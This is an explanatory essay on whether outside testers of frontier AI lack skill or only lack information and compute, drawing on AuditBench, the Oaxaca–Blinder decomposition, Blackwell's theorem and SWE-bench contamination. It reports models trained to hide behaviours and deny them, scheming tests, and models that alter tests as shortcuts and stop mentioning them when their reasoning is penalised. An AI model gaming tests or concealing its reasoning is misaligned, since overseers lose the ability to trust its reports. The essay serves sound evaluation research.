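# Do outside testers of frontier AI lack skill, or information and compute?

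## Who tests frontier models from outside, and why they are called less expert

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The companies that train them, called developers, test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network without human help. Government institutes, non-profits, firms and universities run similar tests from outside. Developers often describe these outside testers as less expert, and some of the testers agree. They may be right, but developers also have things that skill can't supply: records of how they trained the model, unreleased versions, in-house software, computing power and time. Outside testers usually get a small share of these, and testers who lack them will look less skilled whether or not they are.

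### How developers make and test a model

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts, developers build a model in stages. In the first major stage, pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images and other data through the model, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Each mistake leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but does not yet reliably respond in useful or appropriate ways.

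In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the base model further on chosen examples, rewarding outputs it wants and penalising those it does not. Much of what users recognise as the model's character comes from this stage, including its refusals of harmful requests. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, so the staff who post-train a model also test it repeatedly. Finally, the developer surrounds the model with other software, including web access, tools, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Someone who uses the model through a public account encounters both the refusals and the filters. Outsiders know little about how most developers carry out any of these stages, and least of all about models that a company uses only internally.

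A dangerous capability test gives the model a task that stands in for a real harm. Testers may have it attack a simulated network, or ask it the laboratory questions that someone trying to make a weapon would get stuck on. The developer compares the result with a threshold, and if the model has crossed it, adds safeguards and tests those too. A high score is fairly easy to interpret, but a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out.

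Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's capabilities. A model asked for the prime factors of a thirty-digit number, with one written answer and no tools, will almost certainly fail. If the same model can run code, it writes a short program that finds them. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would wrongly report that the model couldn't do it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues on how to divide testing work among governments, companies and others, explains why this problem is so common. Nobody deliberately built in many of these capabilities, so testers can't look them up and have to discover them by trying different instructions, connecting the model to tools, or letting it compute for longer.

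### The outside testers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Agents are models that act on a computer with little supervision, and METR wants to know whether developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though companies give it free use of their models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it some non-public information for a risk report in May 2026.

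Apollo Research, founded in 2023, tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and ran evaluations for all the major developers in 2025, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*. It has since become a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission written into its charter. Apollo Research (2026) cited growing market demand for its research and evaluations as one reason. It is also building a product that monitors AI agents.

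The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works on a larger scale. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and it tests leading models before and after release. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose work includes evaluating models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, so outsiders can study them without its permission.

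Commercial testers tend to sell narrower services. Penetration testers try to break into a developer's systems, and red-teaming firms look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

Academics also publish a great deal about what AI can and cannot do, often using a public account and a small budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits such papers in five applied domains. It credits Apollo with the observation that models which fail a bare test often succeed with better elicitation, and it looks for the same gap in the published literature. Publication timing, access to the developers' interfaces and reporting practices may all affect the size of that gap. Only reporting practices are plainly up to the researcher, so a professor whose paper describes last year's model may still have tested it well.

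### The case against the outsiders

In its strongest form, the claim of an expertise gap is that the developer's team would find more than outside testers even if both had the same model and files, because people learn to get the most out of frontier models mainly where those models are built. On this view, the people who post-trained a model have tested it at every step. They have seen earlier versions fail, they know which instructions and tools make it perform best, and they practised the same skills on the previous model. Outside testers arrive near the end, when every day of testing delays the release.

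The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, makes a much milder version of this argument in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It writes that internal teams "possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes", and that few outside organisations can do rigorous, secure and suitable assessments. It adds that people who combine skill at elicitation with deep knowledge of a subject such as biology "remain scarce". It concludes that outside testing can complement a developer's own safety work but cannot replace it. These claims are plausible, but the Forum is describing its members' practices and views, and does not compare inside and outside testers on the same model. Its members also have an obvious interest in keeping control of the main tests.

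An outside tester concedes much of the point, which is more telling. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the whole of a model's post-training, including the copies saved during training, the data, the rewards, and what the developer did when something looked wrong. Apollo writes that developers have "substantially more context and expertise" for investigating their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly build up. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has no incentive to understate outsiders' expertise. But it argues that understanding how scheming emerges probably takes skills that building a model does not teach, and that a specialist body could gather those skills in one place and apply them to several developers. It also has the impression that the developers' own teams for this work are rushed and short of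 resources.

Officials seem to share the general view that the talent is in the private sector. AISI says it is designed to combine the authority of government with "the expertise and agility of the private sector", and it has hired accordingly. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

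### What "expertise" runs together

Suppose an engineer leaves OpenAI for AISI. She keeps her feel for how models fail, her habit of checking whether a bad score comes from the model or from a fault in the test software, and her years of practice at writing tests. But she loses access to the records of later training runs, unreleased versions of the models, and colleagues who know why a particular dataset was included. After a year or two, her knowledge of OpenAI's models will be mostly out of date, though she will be as skilled as before.

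"Deep knowledge of their systems" is mostly the sort of thing she leaves behind. It makes for better tests, but it is information, and a developer could write down a good part of it and hand it over. The scarcity of people who are good at elicitation, however, is a complaint about skill. Apollo does name "context" and "expertise" separately, though it does not estimate how much of the developers' advantage comes from each.

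The Forum's own account of good practice shows how a lack of information can be confused with a lack of skill. An outsider who wants to repeat a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and the Forum grants that this is "often difficult to achieve". It also advises developers to give assessors "only the minimum information necessary". That advice is reasonable, since a careless assessor could leak trade secrets or an unsafe version of a model. Still, the firms that find outsiders short of knowledge also decide how much information those outsiders get.

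Thurnherr and colleagues first group expertise and data together, writing that much of what is needed of both to develop evaluations is in the private sector. But their criteria for deciding who should develop which test list the required skill and the required level of access to the model separately, and their worked examples show why. In the table, white-box tests look inside the model, black-box tests use only its outputs, and an uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task.

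| Test | Skill needed | Access needed | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, by white-box tests and elicitation | High | Extensive, plus classified information | Government institutes |
| Help with bioweapons from non-classified information, by uplift study | High, in the subject | Nothing special | Funded third parties, possibly developers too |
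| Cyber misuse, by black-box attacks | Medium | Nothing special | Funded third parties, possibly developers too |

The test in the middle row requires a lot of biology knowledge and almost no help from the developer, so a tester who failed at it would have a skill problem. In the top row, even the best biologist in the world would be stuck without the developer's cooperation. According to the memo, public and private bodies can also build expertise over time if they have the resources, so a government can buy skill, though slowly.

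Developers also don't lead in every kind of skill. According to the Forum, they most often bring in outsiders for specialist knowledge of a subject, and in classified areas a developer may lack both the data and the expertise. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* goes further and argues that the expertise needed to mitigate harms often lies outside the companies, because harm depends on the setting in which people use a system. But mitigating harms is a wider job than testing a model for dangerous capabilities, and the essay's argument doesn't establish who is better at that testing.

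### When missing information looks like incompetence

AI Lab Watch is a website where Stein-Perlman (2025) scores AI companies on their safety practices. It once gave Google a poor rating for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, reports in his notes on third-party risk assessment that some people at Google DeepMind found the site less credible or less usable as a result.

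Shlegeris uses the episode to illustrate a dilemma for assessors. If they fill gaps in the information with their best guess, they reward secrecy, because any company doing worse than people would guess is better off keeping quiet. If they mark companies down for silence, they remove that reward, but the marks no longer mean what they appear to mean, and the company can tell its staff that the assessors have no idea what is going on. That claim is most convincing to people who have seen the private facts.

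This is one man's recollection, without names or dates, and AI Lab Watch was grading companies on the information it had, not testing a model. The site's later marks were not all hard on Google either. In July 2025 Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning for dangerous capabilities, the best score of the seven companies, though only 13% for sharing information about risks. But the episode shows how a lack of information can be mistaken for a lack of skill. However skilled he was, Stein-Perlman could not have known what Google had not disclosed, though Google could have told him in an afternoon. To insiders, the result looked like the work of somebody who did not know the subject.

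A test of a model can go wrong in the same way. If an outsider reports that a model cannot do something, and the developer's staff have seen it do that with an internal tool, they will think less of the outsider and may never ask whether the outsider had the tool.

### Why the difference matters for policy

Governments that want better outside testing can require developers to give testers more access, or they can find and train better testers. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing needs evaluators who work inside the developer with access equivalent to an employee's. The Forum says the field still needs agreed terms of access, but it also emphasizes accrediting assessors and training people who know both AI and a field like biosecurity.

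Access rules would require developers to give up some secrecy and perhaps accept some delay, but they could take effect as soon as a law does. Recruiting skilled testers takes years, and public or charitable money would have to compete with the salaries that AI companies pay. If outside testers mostly lack information and compute, most of that money would be wasted on hiring brilliant people who have only the same access to the models as the public. If they mostly lack skill, a law could open developers' records to testers who wouldn't know what to look for.

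Apollo Research describes a chicken-and-egg problem in its own proposed work: outsiders cannot learn to assess training runs without seeing some, and developers are reluctant to show them to people who have not yet learned. It proposes starting with old training runs, or narrow slices of new ones, because leaking these would do the developer less harm.

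## How to tell a gap in skill from a gap in information or compute

A gap between two testers is a gap in inputs, such as information or compute, if a document, a credential or a budget would close it within days, and a gap in skill if closing it takes practice. An outsider who underrates a model because she never saw the developer's exact test instructions needs a document. If she can't reach an unreleased version of the model, she needs a login, and if she cut every run short to save money, she needs a bigger budget. But if she can't tell a weak model from broken test software, she needs practice, because nothing the developer sends her will fix that within days.

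Outside testers often lack both skill and information or compute, and the two gaps are easy to confuse. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, mention budget and technical expertise together as limited resources for auditors of AI systems. A grant can fix a short budget in a week, but expertise takes longer to build, even for an auditor with plenty of money.

### Knowing which tool to trust

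Some cases are harder to sort because they involve both information and skill. For example, a developer's staff may know from experience that one of their dozen in-house programs for probing a model keeps raising false alarms. An engineer could put that fact in a short note, but may not be able to explain how to recognize when a particular result is noise. A practical approach is to give outside testers the note along with the tool, and count any gap that remains after a few days as a gap in skill.

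The remaining gap can be large. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Its success rate stayed at about 35% when it was given extra ways to draw text from the model, such as dictating the opening words of the model's answer. The agent often dictated words that the model would probably have produced anyway, and it never used the text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

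The researchers then wrapped the same tools in software that had another model write a wide variety of prompts, and success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Access to the tools therefore helped this agent only when combined with know-how. That know-how was a program that anybody could copy to an outsider in minutes. Once somebody has written a skill into software, it becomes an input that outsiders can be given, like information or compute, so the line between the two kinds of gap moves as developers build better tools.

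The experiment is limited evidence about people because the investigator was a small AI model. The wrapped tools also ran many more prompts, so some of the gain may come from extra compute. None of the 13 set-ups combined the same prompt-writing software with ordinary chat, so we can't tell how much the software would have achieved without the special access.

### The comparison that would settle the matter

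To separate skill from information and compute properly, an experimenter needs four groups: developer staff with and without privileged information and compute, and outsiders with and without them. All four groups look for the same problems for the same number of hours and are scored the same way.

| Problems found out of 20 (invented) | With privileged inputs | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | 16 | 9 |
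| Outside testers | 14 | 8 |

Most of the gap between the developer's staff, who score 16, and the outsiders, who score 8, comes from access to the inputs. With the inputs, the outsiders' score rises from 8 to 14, so access accounts for 6 points of the gap and skill for the remaining 2. The gap can equally be divided by starting with skill. Without the inputs, the developer's staff score 9, which is 1 more than the outsiders, and the inputs then raise their score to 16. Counted in this order, skill accounts for 1 point and access for 7. In ordinary practice people see only the 16 and the 8, and may wrongly conclude that the developer's staff are twice as good.

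Both sums are correct. They differ by 1 because the inputs help the staff find 7 more problems but help the outsiders find only 6 more. This difference is the interaction between skill and access, and it can't be credited to either alone because it appears only when a tester has both. The interaction can also be negative. If the developer's files only listed the model's known faults, a novice might gain more from them than an expert who would have found most of those faults anyway.

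A regulator who opens the files to today's outside testers should expect them to find 6 more problems. A government institute that hires the developer's staff without changing access should expect 1 more. Averaging the two orders gives 6.5 for access and 1.5 for skill, but those averages don't correspond to any decision that anyone has to make.

Labour economists have long done this sum with wages. Their method is the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, after two economists who each published it in 1973, although *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning* (2025) credits the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa with similar principles in 1955. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, sets out the usual case. Men earn more than women on average, and the two groups also differ in schooling and work experience. The economist fits a separate equation for each group,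 in which pay equals the group's characteristics, X, multiplied by what each characteristic earns, β. The gap in average pay, R, then splits into three parts:

R = (X₁ − X₀)β₀ + X₀(β₁ − β₀) + (X₁ − X₀)(β₁ − β₀)

The subscript 1 marks the higher-paid group and 0 the lower-paid group, and the Xs are averages. The term (X₁ − X₀)β₀ is what the lower-paid group would gain if it had the other group's schooling and experience but was still rewarded at its own rates. The term X₀(β₁ − β₀) is what it would gain if it kept its own characteristics but employers rewarded them at the other group's rates. The last term is the interaction.

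The same formula applies to the testers. Let X be 1 for testers with the privileged inputs and 0 for those without. Outsiders then find 8 + 6X problems and staff find 9 + 7X, so the three parts are 6, 1 and 1. From the staff's side, they are 7, 2 and −1. Oaxaca called the choice between the two sides an "index number problem". One merit of the three-part version, as Giesecke and Jann point out in *Decomposition methods*, is that its first two terms both describe changes to the same group.

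Jann also warns that in wage studies, the part of the gap that schooling and experience can't explain is often treated as a measure of discrimination, though it also includes the effects of every difference the economist failed to measure. An experimenter can give the developer's files to half the outsiders at random, which an economist can't do with years of schooling, but nobody can assign skill at random. The 2 problems credited to skill would likewise include the effects of anything else that sets the developer's staff apart. They would also include the benefit of earlier access, because people who have worked with the files for years have had practice that a newcomer could get only with the same access.

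Staff can't forget what they know about their own model, so "staff without inputs" would have to work on another company's model, or on one with planted problems like those in *AuditBench*. Planted problems also help because the experimenter knows there are 20 to find.

Luck is the other obstacle, and Jann remarks that most studies using the method give no margin of error. If each problem is treated as a separate toss of a weighted coin, with one team in each of the four groups, the standard error of the interaction (roughly the amount by which chance would typically shift it) is about 4 problems. Chance alone could therefore easily produce an estimate of 1, and it would take about 70 teams in each group to distinguish a true interaction of 1 from chance. The gain of 6 from giving outsiders the inputs is easier to detect, because it is twice its standard error even with one team per group.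 Real teams differ in ability, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic. Still, a fairly small trial could show whether access matters a lot, though it could reveal almost nothing about the interaction.

### Why fuller information sets a ceiling

A theorem in statistics limits how much skill can help a tester who has less information. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied when one source of information is better than another for every possible purpose. He used "experiment" to mean any procedure whose result depends at least partly on an unknown fact. For a tester, the unknown fact is what the model is really like, and the result is whatever she gets to see.

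Write μ for a table of the insider's chances, with a row for each thing that might be true of the model and a column for each thing the insider might see. Write ν for the outsider's table. The outsider's evidence is a degraded copy of the insider's if there is a third table, Q, such that

ν = μQ

Each row of Q gives, for one thing the insider might see, the chances of what the outsider sees instead. Q can blur or discard some of the insider's evidence, but it can't add information about the model. By Blackwell's theorem, such a Q exists exactly when everyone, whatever their aims and prior beliefs, can do at least as well with μ as with ν.

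Half of the proof is easy, and it contains the main idea. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, a person with the fuller evidence can randomize it according to Q to produce evidence just like the outsider's. She can then do whatever the cleverest possible outsider would do with it. She can therefore match any outsider, and may do better by using the full evidence. The converse is harder to prove. In 1951 Blackwell proved it only for cases with two possible truths, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, covered experiments with any number of outcomes.

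In a second invented case, a tester must judge a model that is equally likely to be either of two kinds. The candid kind takes shortcuts, such as altering a test instead of fixing the program, in 10% of runs and mentions every one in the reasoning it writes before answering. The concealing kind takes shortcuts in 40% of runs but mentions only a quarter of them, because its developer penalised written reasoning that mentioned shortcuts. With either kind, the tester therefore sees a shortcut mentioned in 10% of runs. Assume that the shortcuts leave no other trace a tester could find, so the tester can tell the two kinds apart only by knowing how the model was trained.

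| What is true of the model | Outsider sees an admission | Outsider sees none | Insider reads of a penalty | Insider reads of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 10% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Concealing | 10% | 90% | 100% | 0% |

The outsider's two rows are identical, so each run leaves the odds even, as they began, and she will guess the kind correctly half the time however clever she is. Her safest single estimate of the shortcut rate is 25%, which is wrong by 15 percentage points either way. The insider can learn the kind by reading one page of the training record. She could also reproduce the outsider's evidence by ignoring the record and rolling a ten-sided die for each run, but the outsider can't reproduce hers, because no Q will turn two identical rows into different ones.

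More compute wouldn't help the outsider either, since after a million runs she would still see admissions in 10% of them. If the concealing kind instead admitted shortcuts in 11% of runs, more compute would help, because about 10,000 runs would let her tell the two kinds apart with roughly one mistake in twenty. An outsider who fails can therefore check whether more runs bring her closer to the answer. She may be short of compute if they do, but otherwise she probably needs different information or a better test.

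The theorem takes the evidence as given, so it leaves out the possibility of designing a better test. A resourceful tester might set a task with a hidden check that catches a model altering the tests, which would give her new evidence and change her table. Much of a tester's skill consists of inventing checks like this, so the ceiling holds only if the insider can run every test the outsider can. Developers usually can, but not when an outsider has classified information about weapons, for instance. Neither side's evidence is then a degraded copy of the other's, and the theorem doesn't rank them. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accordingly describes Blackwell's ranking as only a partial order. Worse evidence also doesn't always do harm. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) notes that degrading information can leave the expected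 result unchanged, as it will when the lost details don't affect the decision.

### Why real insiders may fall short of it

The ceiling is what a perfect reasoner could do with the insider's evidence, and the theorem doesn't show that real insiders reach it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) show how far trained people can fall short. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays and varied whether each reader also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI program's predictions, both or neither. They judged the readings against the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists.

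The clinical history reduced the radiologists' error by 4.0%. The AI predictions, which were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, brought no improvement on average. The radiologists paid attention to the predictions but gave them too little weight, and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The predictions helped when they showed with high confidence that a disease was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. Extra evidence would never make a perfect reasoner do worse on average, and these were professionals doing a familiar task.

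The easy half of Blackwell's proof assumes that people can ignore information without doing worse. According to *Irrelevant Information Interferes With Making Decisions, New Research Reveals* (2020), a news release from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, an experiment with 222 individual tests found that they can't. Irrelevant details took up people's time and effort and led to worse choices. Similarly, the success rate of the agent in *AuditBench* fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries of 50 conversations that another auditing program had held with the model, partly because it followed the summaries' leads instead of exploring for itself. With a tool meant to make the models more honest, the agent's success rate was lower still, at 22.3%, because the models began reporting faults they did not have.

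A developer's staff may have the best evidence available and still use it badly, and an outsider who reasons well from poorer evidence may outperform them. That would show only that the staff could have made better use of their information and compute, not that these are worthless.

### Incentives, time and the choice of question

In a well-known forecasting contest, members of the public seem to have beaten US intelligence analysts, predicting world events about 30% more accurately even though the analysts could draw on classified information. This doesn't prove that skill matters more than access, as people sometimes assume, because the contest didn't test insiders without classified information or outsiders with it. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) rightly treats the claim that forecasters beat experts as separate from the claim that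 they beat experts who have classified information.

The two sides also differed in ways that have little to do with skill or access to secret information. Oliver lists some of them in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The organisers paid the public forecasters in gift cards and combined their forecasts with a different formula, and the analysts may have trusted secret information too much because it was secret. Any of these could account for some of the 30%, but the comparison can't show how much.

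Incentives would be a bigger worry with AI testers than with radiologists. A developer's employee who finds a serious fault may delay a release that she and her colleagues have worked on for months. An outside firm may want another contract from the same developer, and an academic may want a striking result. A team that finds fewer problems may therefore have looked less hard. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this by offering some of their radiologists, chosen at random, a chance at a $120 bonus that rose with accuracy, and found no significant difference. A trial with AI testers could copy this check, though $120 is small compared with a share in the developer.

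Time is partly an input, because a developer that allows outsiders five days could have allowed more. An experimenter must therefore either give every group the same hours or count the extra days as part of access. It also matters whether testers can choose when to work. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) objects to a comparison between analysts who forecast on an internal market and analysts who wrote reports. The forecasters had volunteered, so the market may have attracted the people who were best at forecasting. They also chose when to forecast and when to revise, while policymakers' requests to the report writers were always urgent. Likewise, a developer's employee can return to a puzzling result months later, when an outsider's contract has ended.

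The choice of question could do the most damage, because it can determine the result in advance. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of a definite claim, such as that a system complies with a rule. Once the auditor has chosen the claim, she can largely calculate what access she needs. They argue that auditors should at least be able to run their own queries on a system and see its outputs, but add that such audits can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. In the invented case above, such an audit also couldn't establish that a model is candid, because any rule based on admissions alone would flag candid and concealing models equally often. A rule that wrongly flagged 5% of the candid models would catch only 5% of the concealing ones.

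If an experimenter picks 20 problems that all show up in a model's ordinary answers, the privileged inputs will seem to matter very little, but they will seem to be nearly all that matters if she picks 20 that the developer's staff found by reading training records. A fair trial would include both kinds of problem, let both sides nominate them, and report the scores for each kind separately.

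## Knowing how the model was trained

Four facts about training can change what a test result means: whether the training data included the test questions, what the developer filtered out of that data, which tasks and rewards it used in post-training, and whether it rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. Testers can only partly infer these from the model's answers, but a developer could describe all four in a few pages.

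### Whether the model had seen the questions

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public Python projects. For each problem, the model gets a description of a real bug and the unfixed code, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and the score became a standard measure of progress. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 because, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of the hidden tests were faulty and the models' training data included some of the problems and answers, which is known as contamination.

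To look for faulty tests, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features it did not specify.

A model can pass even an unfair test if its training data included the answer. In one problem from Django, a program for building websites, the tests require a new setting, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 included the setting, and when OpenAI read its chain of thought, they found a detail from Django's published release notes, that the setting arrived in about version 4.1. The result is therefore mostly evidence of memory, and a tester can learn little from it about how the model would handle a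 fault that nobody has fixed yet. A tester who saw only the model's solution might credit it with unusual insight into what the programmers needed.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or 6.2% of the set. The best score in the industry had risen by 6 percentage points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The model may not have solved all 31 from memory, but contamination on this scale could look like six months of progress. Outsiders can also use the flawed problems as a rough check. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, so a score well above that is a reason to suspect contamination.

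Outsiders can go further than this without the developer's help. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, looking for details that could only have come from training. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced some of the fixes or problem descriptions. Given only the ID of one problem, Gemini produced details of its text and the exact fix. OpenAI was an outsider to two of these models, and it published the same kind of evidence about its own.

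This method can prove that a model saw a problem, but it gives only a minimum count of contaminated problems, because a model may benefit from a fix that it can no longer recite. A developer can search its training data for all 500 problems and compare the model's scores on the ones it finds with its scores on the rest. To make that comparison, an outsider needs the data or somebody at the developer who will run the search.

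Finding the faulty tests, by contrast, takes no secret knowledge of training, since anybody can read the problems. Epoch AI, an independent research group, had estimated an error rate of 5–10%, though its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the set "Flawed". The 82 faulty problems OpenAI reported are 16.4% of the set. The two may have counted errors differently, but OpenAI could also pay for many runs and several engineers per problem.

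OpenAI also erred when it recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and it later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer set's tasks are broken. Models were passing 80.3% of the tasks by then, so they must have passed broken tasks making up at least about a tenth of the set. Some of the broken tasks had tests loose enough to accept an incomplete fix, which would explain part of this, and memorization might explain more. A tester can't distinguish these explanations from the score alone.

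### What the developer filtered out

Suppose a model gets 30% on multiple-choice questions about growing dangerous viruses, where guessing would get 25%. A tester who knows nothing about the training data will probably report that the model can't help much with such work.

If the developer left virology papers in the data, this is a reasonable conclusion, though a larger model might learn more from the same papers. If the developer removed them, the model may be able to reason well about viruses and lack only the facts. The tester should put some of the missing papers into the prompt and ask again, because an attacker could do the same. The developer may also have kept the papers but used post-training to stop the model from answering such questions well. In that case the knowledge is probably still there, and the tester should try to recover it with unusual prompts or fine-tuning.

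A tester who knows what the developer filtered out therefore knows which experiment to run next. Without that information, she could still run all of them if she had enough time, money and access to the model, so extra compute can sometimes make up for missing information.

Published documents rarely show whether a model was trained on particular material. A system card is a developer's public account of how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that filters reduce personal information and help keep out "harmful or sensitive content", but its only example of such content is sexual material, including material involving minors. A virologist can't tell from this whether the model was trained on papers in her field. OpenAI's card for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking uses nearly the same sentences. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions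 removing duplicates and filtering for safety and quality, but doesn't list what was removed either. It does disclose that the model had access to a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, which anyone testing its mathematics would want to check against the test questions.

Developers have good reasons for some of this vagueness. A precise list of removed material could help somebody put it back, and the make-up of the data is a trade secret. But developers could still share these details with testers in confidence.

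### Which tasks earned rewards

OpenAI told the public more about how it trained GPT-5 to be honest. Its earlier o3 model sometimes made false claims about what it had done. So OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks it could not complete, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. Some were coding jobs with an obstacle the model could not remove. Others involved a broken web browser or a question about a missing image. OpenAI then tested the model on similar situations and on AbstentionBench, a set of questions from other researchers that includes many with no proper answer.

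| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers: coding jobs | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers: broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers: missing images | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench: share of unanswerable questions the model declined | 44% | 53% |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to report when an image is missing, and the third row shows that the training worked. This is useful because people do forget to attach images, but the result is weak evidence about how the model behaves in situations its training didn't cover. Someone who saw only the third row, without knowing about the training, might conclude that GPT-5 had become far more honest.

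AbstentionBench is probably a better guide to those. The failure rate there fell from 56% to 47%, a reduction of about a sixth, compared with nine tenths for missing images. Practice may not explain the whole difference, because AbstentionBench may be harder and some of its questions resemble the training tasks. Still, knowing which tasks OpenAI had rewarded would lead a tester to give the last row more weight than the others, which they would otherwise have no reason to do.

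OpenAI could check for flattery in its users' conversations, which outside testers could not sample. It had scored GPT-5's replies for flattery and used the score as a reward in training, so a good result on a similar test might mean only that the model had learned what the scoring system rewarded. On a test with a fixed set of conversations, which outsiders could also have run, GPT-5's main non-reasoning version scored 0.052, against 0.145 for its predecessor GPT-4o, a fall of 64%. OpenAI also sampled replies to real users in early trials, where flattery fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The improvement therefore seems real, unless the scoring of the live replies had the same flaws as the reward.

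Anyone can read about these rewards in the system card, so overlooking them would be the tester's own mistake. But the card describes the training tasks only in outline. She would need to see the tasks themselves to work out how much of an improvement comes from practice, or at least see enough of them to write a test unlike any of them.

### Whether training touched the written reasoning

Testers often read a model's chain of thought to check whether it is cheating. This works less well if the developer has rewarded or penalised what the model writes there. For example, if a grading program penalises any attempt whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model gets the same reward whether it stops taking shortcuts or only stops mentioning them.

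*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's longer safety report. During the run, the model's use of words associated with cheating fell by 61%, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

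Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a 61% fall in wording about shortcuts and reported success. That fall also overstates how many shortcuts the model stopped mentioning. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. The model may have kept mentioning most of its shortcuts, but in fewer or milder words.

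A tester who knows about the penalty can make a simple correction. Suppose she finds 20 disclosed shortcuts in 100 attempts. If 11.2% of the model's shortcuts go undisclosed, the true number is about 23, but if 36.4% do, it is about 31. She can't tell which is right from the 20 disclosures alone. The 36.4% figure comes from one model at the end of one run, so a tester who learned of such a penalty elsewhere would need to measure the undisclosed share for that model.

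Google has fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. But this was a small run that was not part of any released model, and a larger one might have gone differently.

The real case is also easier for outsiders than the invented one in the previous section, where only the model's own admissions revealed the shortcuts. In the real case, the shortcuts left signs in the solutions, and a skilled tester who examined those closely could have found many that the model didn't mention. But this is slow work, and she would be much more likely to do it if somebody had told her about the penalty.

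### What METR asked OpenAI

METR got some of these facts about GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It spent three weeks testing the model for dangers from AI acting on its own, and sent OpenAI a list of claims about the model and its training to confirm or deny. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls this list an "assurance checklist". The checklist was meant to make METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading.

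OpenAI's system card pairs METR's main assumptions with summaries of some of the answers.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
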